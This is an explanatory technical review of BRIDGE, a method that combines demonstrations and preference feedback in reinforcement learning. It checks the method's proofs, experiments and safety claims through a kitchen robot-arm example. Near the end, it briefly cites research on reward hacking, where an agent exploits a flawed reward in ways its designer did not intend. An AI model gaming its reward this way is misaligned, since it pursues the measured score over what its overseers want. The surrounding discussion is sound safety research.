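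A shorter route seems to avoid both problems. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) bounds the distance between the demonstrator under the true dynamics and the fitted policy under the fitted dynamics. The squared distance is at most of the order of (log(|Π|/δ) + log(|𝓜|/δ))/n, where |𝓜| is the number of candidate dynamics models. The bound holds because the fitted policy and dynamics model jointly maximise the probability of the recordings, so the general theory applies to them as a pair.

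This bound combines the second and third steps of the detour into one and removes the need for γ_min and C. H remains only inside the logarithm in β. The radius would be at most about α/√n + 2β/√n. The radius in Theorem 4.2 is never smaller than this, so the theorem's conclusion should hold despite the gaps, apart from the exact constants.

The shorter route would also make the set smaller. With the same constants, the radius for the three-state arm falls from 0.38 to between 0.21 and 0.23. This excludes the policy that moves fast with a tilted cup, which is at a distance of 0.28 and was in the original set only because of a loose step in the proof.

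### From a radius to a list of policies

The theorem defines the set by a condition, but the agent needs actual policies to try. In a test task with five states and four actions, Macuglia and colleagues checked whether each of the 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic policies fell within the radius. Their second task, a grid of 16 squares with five actions, has about 150 billion deterministic policies, so they drew 500,000 at random and kept those close enough to the clone, which left fewer than 50.

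They expect a sample of this size to contain nearly optimal policies. But it covers only about three in every million policies, so the demonstrator's exact policy is very unlikely to be on the agent's list, even though the theorem places that policy within the radius.

For simulated robots with continuous movements, almost all random policies are useless, so the researchers built candidates by adding small or large amounts of noise to the clone's parameters. They also left out the dynamics model and replaced the Hellinger distance with the distance between average features. The method still restricts exploration to policies near the clone, but Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply to the resulting set.

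### What the guarantee covers

The set defined in the theorem contains the demonstrator's policy with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of demonstrations. This guarantee requires independent demonstrations from a single policy, a positive γ_min whose value the agent knows or underestimates, and realisability for both the policy and the dynamics.

The set is guaranteed to include the *best* policy, with the same probability, only if the demonstrator followed that policy. Macuglia and colleagues assume this by using the same symbol, π*, for the policy that produced the recordings and for the one with the highest score. If the owner of the arm demonstrates a careful movement but would prefer a brisk one, the brisk policy may lie outside the radius, and no later answer can add it to the set.

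The theorem also guarantees nothing about the other members of the set. Macuglia and colleagues call it a "safe set", and their abstract describes the cloned policy as safe, but the definition includes no cost or limit on harm. A member must resemble the cloned policy in most episodes, as predicted by a model that may be wrong. In the three-state example, the policy that moves fast with a tilted cup is a member whether the fast movement saves the cup or smashes it.

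## Why does searching only inside the set make learning cheaper?

Once it has the offline confidence set, BRIDGE collects preferences with nearly the same loop as Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, but it only considers policies from the set. These policies are similar, so the agent can't lose much reward by running one instead of another. The benefit is largest at the start and fades later, because the agent also learns less from comparing similar policies.

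### One round inside the set

In every round, the agent tests each policy in the offline set against all the others. Policy π stays in the online confidence set if, for every rival π′,

ŵ·(φ(π) − φ(π′)) + γ u(π, π′) + b(π) + b(π′) ≥ 0

The first two terms are the same as in the unrestricted algorithm's test. The *bonuses* b allow for errors in the dynamics model, and the unrestricted algorithm also uses them when the dynamics are unknown.

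The agent improves its model by pooling the demonstrator's experience with its own. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 slow movements in the lifting state, 50 of which tilted the cup. The arm then makes 100 more, and 8 of them tilt it. The new estimate of the probability that a slow movement tilts the cup is 58/1,100, or about 5.3%. Without the recordings, the arm would have to estimate this probability from its own 100 attempts.

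A policy's bonus adds up one term per step, averaged over the trajectories the policy would produce in the model:

b(π) = average of Σ min(4WB, 8WB √(U/N))

N is the pooled number of times anyone has taken this action in this state, U depends on the data only through slowly growing logarithms, and W and B are the upper limits on the lengths of the weight and feature vectors. An untried action counts for 4WB. The scores of two policies can differ by at most 2WB, so a policy that takes one untried action per episode stays in the online set whatever the judge answers. In the three-state task with 100,000 demonstrations, a slow movement with a tilted cup counts for only about 0.3WB, because the recordings contain about 10,000 such movements.

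The agent then runs the pair of policies that maximises γu(π¹, π²) + b(π¹) + b(π²). In the three-state task, the bonus is higher for moving fast with a tilted cup because the demonstrator never did this.

### Which movements happen in the kitchen?

In the pseudocode of Macuglia and colleagues, the agent draws the two trajectories from its learned model before the judge compares them. If the pseudocode were followed literally, the arm would never move and its owner would compare two simulations. This doesn't fit the rest of the method, although it would be very safe. Regret depends on how the policies perform under the true dynamics, and the pooled counts need real transitions. Simulated transitions would increase N and shrink the bonus without adding information about the kitchen. The pseudocode for known dynamics also draws both trajectories from the true environment.

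The agent probably uses its model to calculate distances, average features and bonuses, and then runs the chosen pair in the world.

The experiments relied on the true environment even more. To estimate a policy's average features, the researchers sampled 100 trajectories from the true dynamics in the discrete tasks and 200 in the continuous ones. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. A real arm would have to perform every trajectory, even for policies that the judge's answers might soon rule out, and these movements would not count toward the regret.

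### Similar policies have similar features

The Hellinger distance between two policies limits how far apart their average features can be. If no feature vector is longer than B, then changing the probabilities of trajectories by a total of Σ|P(τ) − Q(τ)| moves the average by at most B times that total. The total is never more than 2√2 times the Hellinger distance. Two members of the set can lie on opposite sides of the clone, each at the full radius r, so they are at most 2r apart. This gives

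length of φ(π¹) − φ(π²) ≤ 4√2 B r

Without the restriction, the difference can be as long as 2B. The radius shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so with more demonstrations the features must lie closer together.

In their main text, Macuglia and colleagues write this limit as 4√2B/√n, which leaves out the constants in the radius, including the number of states, actions and steps. For the three-state task with 100,000 demonstrations, their formula gives 0.018B. The actual radius of 0.38 gives 2.15B, which is more than the limit of 2B that holds anyway, so the general argument guarantees no saving here.

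The limit is much tighter for deterministic policies, because the total change in probability is then exactly twice the share of episodes that reach a disagreement. If two policies each disagree with the clone in at most r² of episodes, they disagree with each other in at most 2r², so their features differ by at most 4Br². This limit is 0.58B in the example, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. BRIDGE's proof doesn't use the tighter limit, although its radius is for deterministic policies.

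### From small differences to low regret

When the dynamics are known, the regret in one round is at most 2γ times the uncertainty u of the chosen pair. The remaining step is to bound the sum of these uncertainties over T rounds.

Each comparison multiplies the determinant of the data matrix V by 1 + u². The determinant is a measure of how much the agent has learned, and short feature differences can only increase it slowly. If no difference is longer than ε, and V starts large enough to keep u below 1, then

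Σ u² ≤ 2d log(1 + Tε²/(dκλ))

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. The total uncertainty is therefore at most

Σ u ≤ √(2dT log(1 + Tε²/(dκλ)))

The effect is easy to see with a single feature and a V that starts at 1:

| Rounds | Total uncertainty, differences of 1 | Total uncertainty, differences of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
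| 10 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 19 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 181 |

Making the differences ten times smaller cuts the total by 80% over the first ten rounds but by only 9% over 10,000. The reduction shrinks because each comparison adds only a hundredth as much to V, so the agent stays uncertain for longer.

With unknown dynamics, the bonuses add a further term. Theorem 4.1 of Macuglia and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

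total regret ≤ Õ(√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T/√(n γ_min))

The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors, and here it also omits the number of states, features and steps. γ_min is the demonstrator's minimum visitation probability, as in the radius.

For a fixed number of rounds T, the bound goes to zero as the number of demonstrations n grows. For a fixed n, the bound eventually grows with T like √(T log T), which is no slower than the bound for the unrestricted algorithm. The demonstrations therefore help most while T is small compared with n.

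### Does the proof hold?

The appendix first treats the simpler case of known dynamics. Its proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality but omits the factor √T from the result. Macuglia and colleagues conclude that regret stays constant with enough demonstrations and otherwise grows only like √(log T). In the one-feature example with differences of 0.1, their formula gives a total uncertainty of 3.0 after 10,000 rounds, but the true total is 181. With √T restored, the claims of constant regret don't follow. The main theorem keeps the factor, so this mistake doesn't affect it.

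The term for the dynamics has a different problem. If the recordings contain a particular action in a particular state N times, and the agent tries it M more times, the bonuses are proportional to

1/√(N+1) + 1/√(N+2) + … + 1/√(N+M)

For 10,000 recordings and 100 new attempts, this sum is about 1.0. The proof drops a factor of √N and replaces the sum with 2√(M/N), which is only 0.2. When T is below n, the corrected term is T/√(n γ_min). It still goes to zero as n grows, but keeping it below a fixed level requires a number of demonstrations proportional to T², rather than to T as with the published term.

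The proof also assumes that the demonstrations cover whatever the agent will do. For actions and states the demonstrator never visits, N starts at zero and the demonstrations don't reduce the bonus. Macuglia and colleagues write that these cases contribute negligibly to regret because optimal policies don't visit them. However, the agent also runs policies that aren't optimal, and the bonus steers it towards these cases. A repair looks possible, because a policy in the set can reach them in only a small share of episodes, roughly proportional to r². The proof would have to add this step, which would probably make its constants larger.

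The detailed theorem in the appendix is weaker than Theorem 4.1. It has T/√n inside the logarithm instead of T/n, and an extra term proportional to √T/n^(1/4). The T/√n appears because the proof uses the radius where it should use the radius squared, and correcting this gives the T/n in Theorem 4.1. The proof does not derive the factor of 1/n^(1/4) in the extra term.

These problems are in the October 2025 version. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, Macuglia and colleagues claim more generally that their regret bounds shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. That claim still looks right, but the October version doesn't completely prove the exact rate in Theorem 4.1.

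### Is exploring better than using the clone?

Macuglia and colleagues ask when demonstrations and preferences together are provably better than either alone. Their bound is better than the one for preferences alone as long as T isn't much larger than n, but it compares less favourably with demonstrations alone.

An agent that simply runs the clone in every round loses about the same amount each time. If the demonstrator is optimal but random, the total loss is at most of the order of T/√n. If the demonstrator is optimal and deterministic, it is at most of the order of T/n. The table compares these rates with BRIDGE's for 1,000 demonstrations, leaving out all constants and BRIDGE's term for the dynamics:

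| Rounds | BRIDGE | Clone of a random demonstrator | Clone of a deterministic demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 32 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 679 | 3,162 | 100 |
| 10 million | 9,597 | 316,228 | 10,000 |

When T is well below n, BRIDGE's bound is no better than that of the clone of a random demonstrator. Any agent that picks policies from the set and ignores every answer also has a bound of the order of T/√n, because the policies in the set are so similar. The preferences begin to improve the bound only when T approaches n. BRIDGE's bound falls below that of the clone of a deterministic demonstrator only after about nine million rounds.

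These are upper bounds, so either method's actual regret could be much lower. The hidden constants also differ. For deterministic policies, the tighter limit on feature differences would improve BRIDGE's rate to T/n for small T as well, so part of its disadvantage comes from the analysis.

Still, BRIDGE's assumptions favour the clone. If γ_min is 0.05, as in the three-state task, a deterministic policy that ever contradicts the demonstrator does so in at least 5% of the demonstrator's episodes. 88 demonstrations are then enough to rule out such a clone with 90% probability, by the counting argument for deterministic policies. The remaining clone behaves exactly like the demonstrator and has no regret if the demonstrator is optimal. With the same 88 demonstrations, BRIDGE's radius is above 1, so its set still contains every policy.

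Preferences are more useful when the demonstrator is not optimal, because the clone repeats the demonstrator's shortcomings in every round, while BRIDGE can find a better policy if the set contains one. The online part of the argument would still work if the best policy in the set replaced the best policy overall. But Theorem 4.1 assumes an optimal demonstrator, so it does not quantify this improvement.

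Work on simpler or more conventional problems has come closer to guaranteeing results competitive with both purely offline and purely online methods. Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, study single choices with numerical rewards and no states. Their algorithm relies on the offline data in early rounds and explores more as the planned number of rounds grows. They prove that it is competitive with both kinds of method. BRIDGE's radius doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the agent searches the same set however many rounds are planned.

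*Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* studies imperfect demonstrators in ordinary reinforcement learning. Its first algorithm, iPSRL, uses information about how the demonstrator chooses actions. If the demonstrator is competent enough, iPSRL's regret, averaged over the problems the agent considers possible, falls exponentially as the dataset grows, much faster than 1/√n. iPSRL is computationally impractical, but a more practical version, iRLSVI, had significantly lower regret in tests than learning without offline data.

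### Exploration at the edge of the set

BRIDGE chooses pairs of policies that differ in ways it hasn't tested, so the two policies are usually far apart. If the features of two policies differ by some amount, at least one policy must differ from the clone by at least half that amount. The rule therefore tends to pick policies near the edge of the set, where they resemble the demonstrator least. With one feature and policies spread evenly around the clone, the agent would start by running the two extremes rather than the clone.

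In the three-state task, the set contains only two policies, the clone and the one that moves fast with a tilted cup. The second has the larger bonus and differs from the clone, so the arm runs it in every round until the answers rule it out. During that time, the arm would move fast with a tilted cup in about eight of every 100 rounds, which the demonstrator never did in 100,000 episodes.

Ruling the policy out could take far more than the thousands of comparisons the unrestricted algorithm needed. If the feature differences are a tenth as large, the agent needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to learn the same amount. The regret guarantee still holds because the average loss per round is small, but a small average loss doesn't rule out a rare and serious accident.

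Comparing the policy with the highest estimated score against a random other member of the set would still try policies at the edge, but not in every round. In Macuglia and colleagues' continuous tasks, this rule performed slightly better than choosing the most uncertain pair.

### Other ways to use recorded data

BRIDGE uses demonstrations to decide which policies the agent may run. Other methods use offline data to decide what to ask, or to start with some knowledge of the judge.

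*Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded preferences. Its motivation is the further training of generative models, for example in multi-turn conversations. The recorded preferences may be biased, cover the wrong behaviour, or come from a rater of limited competence, so the paper's method, PSPL, combines them with new online exploration.

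PSPL aims to identify the best policy, and its exploration stage is "pure" exploration, in which only the final policy's quality matters. This makes sense when a bad attempt is just a poor draft that a rater discards, but for the arm in the kitchen, it would ignore every cup broken along the way. The agent also learns something about the judge's weights from recorded preferences before the first round, whereas BRIDGE doesn't try to infer those weights from its demonstrations.

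*OPRIDE* (Yang et al., 2026) avoids new interaction altogether by exploring within a fixed dataset and choosing which recorded behaviour to ask about. In tests on locomotion, manipulation and navigation, it performed well with notably fewer questions than earlier methods.

Sim-OPRL, which Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), instead collects preferences between trajectories generated by a learned model, as BRIDGE's pseudocode would if taken literally. It selects informative comparisons but is pessimistic about behaviour that the data doesn't cover, whereas BRIDGE's bonus favours such behaviour. For the tilted cup, Sim-OPRL's pessimism would count against the fast movement, and the owner could judge that movement without the arm performing it. But the owner would be judging a prediction, and without recordings of fast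 movements with a tilted cup, the model has no data from which to predict a spill.

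## What did experiments with the restricted search measure?

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE in four simulated tasks, and in all four it had lower cumulative regret than either cloning alone or preference learning without the restriction. This suggests that discarding policies far from the clone helps an agent find a good policy with fewer questions. The tests provide much less evidence about safety, because the reported regret leaves out most of what the agent tried while learning, and the version for simulated robots has to run every candidate policy before it can exclude any.

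### Four simulated tasks

Two of the tasks have a handful of states. The other two come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator that robotics researchers often use.

| Task | What the agent does | Demonstrations | Steps per episode | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | Moves between 5 states with 4 actions, each of which sends it to a random other state 30% of the time | 2 | 8 | Counts of states visited and actions taken |
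| Gridworld | Crosses a 4 × 4 grid to a goal worth 10, with four squares worth −1 in one corner | 10 | 10 | Counts of visits to each square |
| Reacher | Moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a random target | 20 | 50 | Average state and action |
| Ant | Walks a four-legged robot forward without flipping over | 30 | 100 | Average state and action |

For the two small tasks, the researchers calculated the optimal policy exactly and recorded demonstrations from it. For the robots, they used demonstrations from experts trained on the true reward with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The tests therefore come close to the theorems' assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. They don't show how BRIDGE would do with an owner who demonstrates one style of movement and prefers another.

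The judge was a program. In the robot tasks, it always picked the trajectory with the higher true reward, so it never made the mistakes that the Bradley-Terry model allows for. The agent also asked the judge to compare ten pairs of trajectories from the same two policies in every round, or 2,000 pairs in a run of 200 rounds.

The researchers wrote both baselines themselves because they found no public code for Foster and colleagues' cloning method or for the preference algorithm in *Dueling RL*. They show the size of BRIDGE's advantage only as curves, averaged over 20 random seeds with 95% confidence intervals. For the small tasks, the appendix instead describes 30 seeds and bands of one standard deviation. Such a band is nearly three times as wide as a 95% interval for the same 30 runs, so a reader can't be sure how clearly the curves are separated.

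### The regret leaves out most of the exploration

In the theory, a round's regret depends on the two policies that the agent runs, but in the experiments it depends on the policy that the agent would choose if it had to stop learning after that round. The researchers compare this policy's expected reward with the expert's and add up the differences.

In the kitchen arm example, suppose the best policy scores 3.5. The arm tries two policies that score 3.1 and 2.1 and learns from the preference between them. Its estimate of the best policy is now a third one, which scores 3.4. The theoretical regret for that round is 0.9, the average shortfall of the two policies it tried. The experimental regret is 0.1, the shortfall of the third policy, and it would still be 0.1 if the second policy had thrown the cup at the wall.

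In the robot tasks, the agent compares the policy it currently rates best with another chosen at random from the set. The regret measured in the experiments roughly covers the top-rated policy but leaves out the random one, which is more likely to behave badly.

If the experiments counted everything the agent ran, BRIDGE's advantage over the unrestricted baseline would probably grow, because that baseline tries many poor policies. The clone doesn't explore, so BRIDGE's advantage over it would probably shrink and might disappear over a short run.

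### How unrestricted was the baseline?

In StarMDP, the preference baseline searches every deterministic policy. Gridworld has too many deterministic policies for that, so the researchers gave the baseline BRIDGE's offline set, which has fewer than 50 policies, and added random policies to bring the total to 1,000.

At least 95% of the baseline's candidates are therefore random, but the baseline also has every policy that BRIDGE has. An agent without demonstrations could not tell which 50 policies resemble the expert's, so the baseline is stronger than real preference learning from scratch, and BRIDGE still beat it. However, the Gridworld test measures only how much it helps to remove about 950 random policies from a list that already contains good ones.

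The robot tasks have a similar design. The researchers tuned the noise they added to the clone so that the pool of candidates would range from useless to nearly optimal policies, with more of the worse ones. BRIDGE keeps the candidates whose average features are close to the clone's, and the baseline apparently searches the whole pool.

Policies far from the clone are usually bad in this pool because the researchers made them by damaging the clone, so a filter that removes them is bound to look useful. The filter would look worse in a pool that also contained good policies far from the clone, such as one that carries the cup faster than the demonstrator ever did.

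The offline filter and the pool probably account for most of the result in the robot tasks. The agent is also supposed to discard policies as the judge's answers come in, but Macuglia and colleagues found that skipping this step made runs much faster and reduced performance only slightly. They also set the multiplier γ by hand, to a much smaller value than the theory requires. Their curves show BRIDGE's set shrinking quickly, which would hardly be possible with the larger value.

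### Does the filter have to run what it excludes?

In the two small tasks, the agent can reject a candidate policy without running it, because it uses its fitted dynamics model to calculate the Hellinger distance between the candidate and the policy cloned from the demonstrations. That model can be very rough. In StarMDP, the two demonstrations contain only 16 transitions, and the deterministic expert that produced them uses at most 5 of the 20 state-action pairs, so the agent starts with no data on at least 15 of them.

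The robot version has no dynamics model. It keeps a candidate if

length of φ(π) − φ(clone) < radius

where φ(π) is the candidate's average feature vector. The researchers needed the 200 simulated episodes behind this average for every policy in the pool, since the agent can't know that a candidate is too far from the clone until it has the candidate's features.

On hardware, this would defeat the purpose of the filter, because a real arm would have to run a badly damaged policy for 200 episodes before the filter could rule it out. The filter also needs many episodes compared with the learning that follows. A learning run of 200 rounds, with ten pairs of trajectories per round, takes 4,000 episodes, and the filter uses that many on just 20 candidates.

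Macuglia and colleagues write that they left out the dynamics model for simplicity and that adding one would work just as in the small tasks. But for Ant, the model would have to learn to predict 105 measurements from 30 short demonstrations, and it would be least reliable for the candidate policies that behave least like the demonstrator.

The agent may be able to filter candidates without a model or new movements. For deterministic policies, the squared distance is the share of episodes with a disagreement, so the agent could count the recorded episodes that reach a state where the candidate would act differently. The robot policies are stochastic, so the agent would have to compare the probabilities that the candidate and the clone assign to the recorded actions. Those estimates become very noisy in long episodes, and the experiments didn't include them.

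### Where did the radius come from?

The radius used in the experiments can't have come from Theorem 4.2, because a radius of 1 or more excludes no policies and the theorem's formula gives much larger values. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives at least 400 for StarMDP with two demonstrations and at least 700 for Gridworld with ten. For Gridworld, the radius would fall below 1 only after about 1.8 million demonstrations, even with the most favourable γ_min.

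The theorem is very conservative, but a less conservative bound doesn't help. The counting argument for deterministic policies leaves out errors in the dynamics model, yet its upper bounds on the share of episodes in which the clone departs from the demonstrator are 460% and 280% for these two tasks. These bounds are uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%.

The Gridworld filter kept fewer than 50 of 500,000 random policies, so its radius must have been below 1. Excluding the others may well have been right, since worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic about a particular task. But the guarantee that the set contains the demonstrator's policy doesn't apply to the sets in these experiments.

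The paper doesn't give the radii used in the four main tests or a rule for choosing them. Other groups can check the settings in the researchers' published code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

A separate test on Reacher shows why anyone using the method needs such a rule. Macuglia and colleagues varied the radius with 20 demonstrations and measured the regret. With a large radius, the filter removed few policies, and performance approached that of the unrestricted baseline. Reducing the radius improved performance until the filter excluded the good policies as well. Regret then rose, because the judge's answers could not restore policies that had been filtered out.

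The researchers could find the best radius because they had the true reward and a simulator in which bad attempts do no harm. The owner of a kitchen robot arm has neither, so trying several radii would mean running the real arm with the policies that the larger radii allow.

### More demonstrations, and worse ones

Another test on Gridworld measured how the size of the offline set depends on the demonstrations. The researchers varied the number of recordings and replaced some of the recorded actions with random ones. The table shows the average share of policies that the filter kept over 100 runs:

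| Demonstrations | No corrupted actions | 10% corrupted | 20% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With clean data, the set shrinks a lot. With 10% corruption, it stops shrinking after about 80 demonstrations, and with 20%, the filter removes almost nothing however many demonstrations there are. These rates apply to each action, and an episode has ten steps, so about 65% of demonstrations contain at least one corrupted action at the 10% rate and about 89% at the 20% rate.

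Random errors by the demonstrator make the set larger. This is better than a small set around a badly fitted clone, but it means the restriction gives little protection when the demonstrator is unreliable. The test also covers only random errors. If a demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, the recordings will be consistent, and more of them would presumably tighten the set around the mistake.

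In the first row, ten clean demonstrations leave 99.9% of policies in the set, but in the main Gridworld test, also with ten, the filter kept at most 0.01%. The two tests must have used different radii or different pools of candidates. The test in the table also didn't use the theorem's radius, which would still be above 40 with 1,000 demonstrations.

Macuglia and colleagues point out that a hundred times as many clean demonstrations make the set about twelve times smaller, which is close to the 1/√n rate in their theory. But the theory predicts this rate for the *radius*, and the number of policies within a radius doesn't have to shrink in proportion to it, so the agreement could be a coincidence. The table also doesn't show how often the demonstrator's own policy stayed in the set, which would have tested the theorem more directly.

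On Reacher, more demonstrations lowered the regret, partly for a reason unrelated to the size of the set. The researchers make all candidates by adding noise to the clone, so a better clone gives the agent better policies to choose from. They observed that BRIDGE quickly settles on the best policy in its set, which suggests that candidate quality was the main limit on performance in this task. In the ICLR version, Macuglia and colleagues also report worse performance for demonstrators with a smaller γ_min, the probability of their rarest behaviour, which is the direction the regret bound predicts.

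### What the features leave out

The choice of feature map had a very large effect on both BRIDGE and the preference baseline. The researchers compared three maps on Reacher. The first averages the squared distance to the target and the squared size of the actions. This is nearly the true reward, so the agent only had to learn how to weigh two relevant numbers, which it did easily. The other two maps are general-purpose. One uses the average state and action, and the other uses only the final state. The agent learned more slowly with these and ended with worse policies, though the average did slightly better than the final state.

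The general-purpose maps can't represent everything in the reward. Reacher penalises harsh movements through the square of the action. Suppose one policy turns a joint with forces of +1, −1, +1 and −1, and another leaves it alone. Both have an average action of zero, so this part of their feature vectors is the same. The judge prefers the policy that leaves the joint alone, but no weights on these features can express that preference.

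The main tests on Reacher and Ant used the average state and action as features. The offline filter in these tasks compares the same features, so a policy that shakes the arm could pass if its averages stay close to the clone's. The Hellinger distance avoids this problem because it compares whole trajectories. The robot version uses a feature distance instead, so it cannot detect some of the behaviour that a safety filter should catch.

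In Gridworld, by contrast, the features count visits to each square and the reward depends only on the squares, so a weighted sum of the features can reproduce the reward exactly. BRIDGE's success there shows how it works when the feature map is right. A designer can't easily ensure that when nobody can write down what they want, which is the reason for asking people for their preferences.

### Accidents and human judges

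The tests reported only regret and didn't count accidents, although two of the tasks would have made this easy. The researchers chose Ant because a clone quickly learns to walk almost as well as the expert but keeps a small probability of sudden catastrophic failure, which takes many more demonstrations to remove. This is very close to the problem safe exploration is meant to solve. They could have reported how often the robot flipped over during learning under each method. Frequent falls do lower a policy's average reward, but that average doesn't distinguish a slow walker from a fast one that sometimes crashes. The demonstrations also lasted only 100 steps, although the task normally allows 1,000, so the robot had less time to fall.

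In Gridworld, the four squares worth −1 could have represented a dangerous area. One step on the goal makes up for ten steps on these squares, so regret is a poor measure of how often the agent entered them. Other work on preferences does report such counts. For example, *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adapted existing policies using preferences and measured a reduction of over 60% in constraint violations and catastrophic failures.

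The experiments also used simulated judges, rather than people, to evaluate the trajectories. This is common in the field because human answers are slow and expensive, but a judge that never errs is unrealistic. Macuglia and colleagues partly address this in the ICLR version by adding noise to the simulated answers. BRIDGE then converges later and has higher regret.

Human errors may also depend on what the person is watching. The owner of the arm might judge slow movements well but miss spills in fast ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested errors that depend on the features of the behaviour. In some settings, they significantly worsened the performance of a leading method designed to withstand noisy answers. BRIDGE is not designed to withstand them, and its estimate of the judge's weights assumes that errors depend only on the difference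 in scores. If the owner consistently misses spills in fast movements, the arm will overrate those movements, and more answers will make it more confident in the error.

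## Does staying close to the demonstrator keep the agent safe?

Staying close to the demonstrator limits how often the agent can cause an accident, but not how bad the accident can be. Macuglia and colleagues write that the offline confidence set keeps exploration out of unsafe regions of the policy space, but any such protection can only come from the Hellinger distance that defines the set. A set built from several safe demonstrators gives a more direct guarantee, although building it requires knowing which features matter for safety.

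### What a small distance implies

Take any event that either happens in an episode or doesn't, such as the cup breaking. Suppose it has probability p under one policy and q under another, and h is the Hellinger distance between the two. If we sort all trajectories into those with the event and those without it, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

1 − h² ≤ √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))

Now write p as sin²a and q as sin²b, with both angles between 0° and 90°. The right-hand side becomes cos(a − b), and the gap between p and q is |sin(a + b) · sin(a − b)|, which is at most |sin(a − b)|. Since the cosine is at least 1 − h², the sine is at most √(1 − (1 − h²)²), so

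|p − q| ≤ h√(2 − h²)

At h = 0.3, this allows a gap of 41 percentage points. The limit is tighter for an accident that the clone never causes. Setting q to zero in the first inequality gives p ≤ h²(2 − h²), or about 17%. A policy that starts about 17% of its episodes with a disastrous action and otherwise copies the clone reaches this limit, at a distance of 0.3 from the clone.

For two deterministic policies under the same dynamics, h² is the share of episodes in which they choose different actions at least once, so the probability of any event differs between them by at most h². At h = 0.3, an accident that the clone never causes can occur in up to 9% of the other policy's episodes.

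| Distance h | Largest gap for any event | Accident the clone never causes, policy may randomise | Same accident, both policies deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.2 points | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 14 points | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 41 points | 17% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 66 points | 44% | 25% |

The three-state arm had a radius of 0.38 after 100,000 demonstrations, which allows such accidents in up to 14% of episodes. Bringing this below 1 in 1,000 would require a radius of about 0.032, which takes about 13 million demonstrations by the formula in Theorem 4.2. These figures also assume that the fitted dynamics model is exact.

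The distance doesn't depend on what happens after the policies disagree. If the worst possible accident breaks a $20 cup, a deterministic policy at a distance of 0.3 adds at most 9% of that, or $1.80, to the average damage per episode. If the arm can also injure someone, the same 9% limit applies to the harm from the injury.

The bound also assumes that every episode is a fresh start. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that this doesn't hold for a driving agent with only one car. One mistake can lead to completely different events, and if it destroys the car, there may be no next episode.

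### A ledge and a detour

A policy can be close to the demonstrator's and still be unsafe. For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels through a warehouse, past the open edge of a loading dock. On 5% of trips, a pallet blocks the way, and the demonstrator waits until someone moves it. Another policy is identical except that on those trips it drives around the pallet and falls off the edge. Its distance from the demonstrator's policy is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the clone has learned to wait, a radius of 0.3 around the clone includes this policy.

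A third policy takes a wide corridor on the other side of the building, where there is no ledge. It turns left at the start of every trip, while the demonstrator turns right. Every episode contains a disagreement, so the policy's distance from the demonstrator is 1, the largest possible. The agent can include this harmless policy only with a radius of 1, which also includes every other policy.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a similar problem in small gridworlds, where an agent can score well on a flawed reward function by doing something its designer didn't want. It compared a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the flawed reward and a policy trained on the true one. It scored each policy by its flawed reward minus a penalty for distance from the safe policy, measured by comparing how often the two policies visit each state.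 In many cases, no penalty size ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the other two, because a penalty large enough to rule out the harmful policy also ruled out the better one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) had better results with a penalty of this kind in more realistic environments. The penalty raised the true reward above the starting policy's, and by more than the industry-standard penalty did. So whether closeness separates good changes from bad ones depends on the task, and the agent can't determine this from the distance alone.

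### Closeness needs no list of harms

The main argument for staying close to the demonstrator is that nobody has to specify in advance what counts as harm. A designer who writes explicit penalties for the kitchen arm might forget to include contact with the owner's elbow. The bound still covers that contact because it holds for every event.

The bound also covers all accidents that the clone never causes, taken together, because "any accident that the clone never causes" is itself an event. At h = 0.3, a deterministic policy can therefore cause such accidents in at most 9% of episodes. That limit is useful against many moderate harms but much too weak for a catastrophe.

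Cohen and colleagues prove a related result without assuming that the environment ever restarts. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, they can also bound its probability under their imitator. The imitator keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. It asks less often as the models' predictions converge.

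In a toy example, the agent recommends restaurants for a travel agency, whose clients quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The agent starts with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

However, this imitator only tries to copy the demonstrator. BRIDGE has to try other behavior to find an improvement, and it can't hand control back to the demonstrator when it is uncertain.

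### What several safe demonstrators have in common

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer which behavior is safe using demonstrations from people who want different things but obey the same rules. For example, drivers turning left and drivers turning right all try to keep their distance from other cars. The method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), doesn't need to be given the rules or each person's goal.

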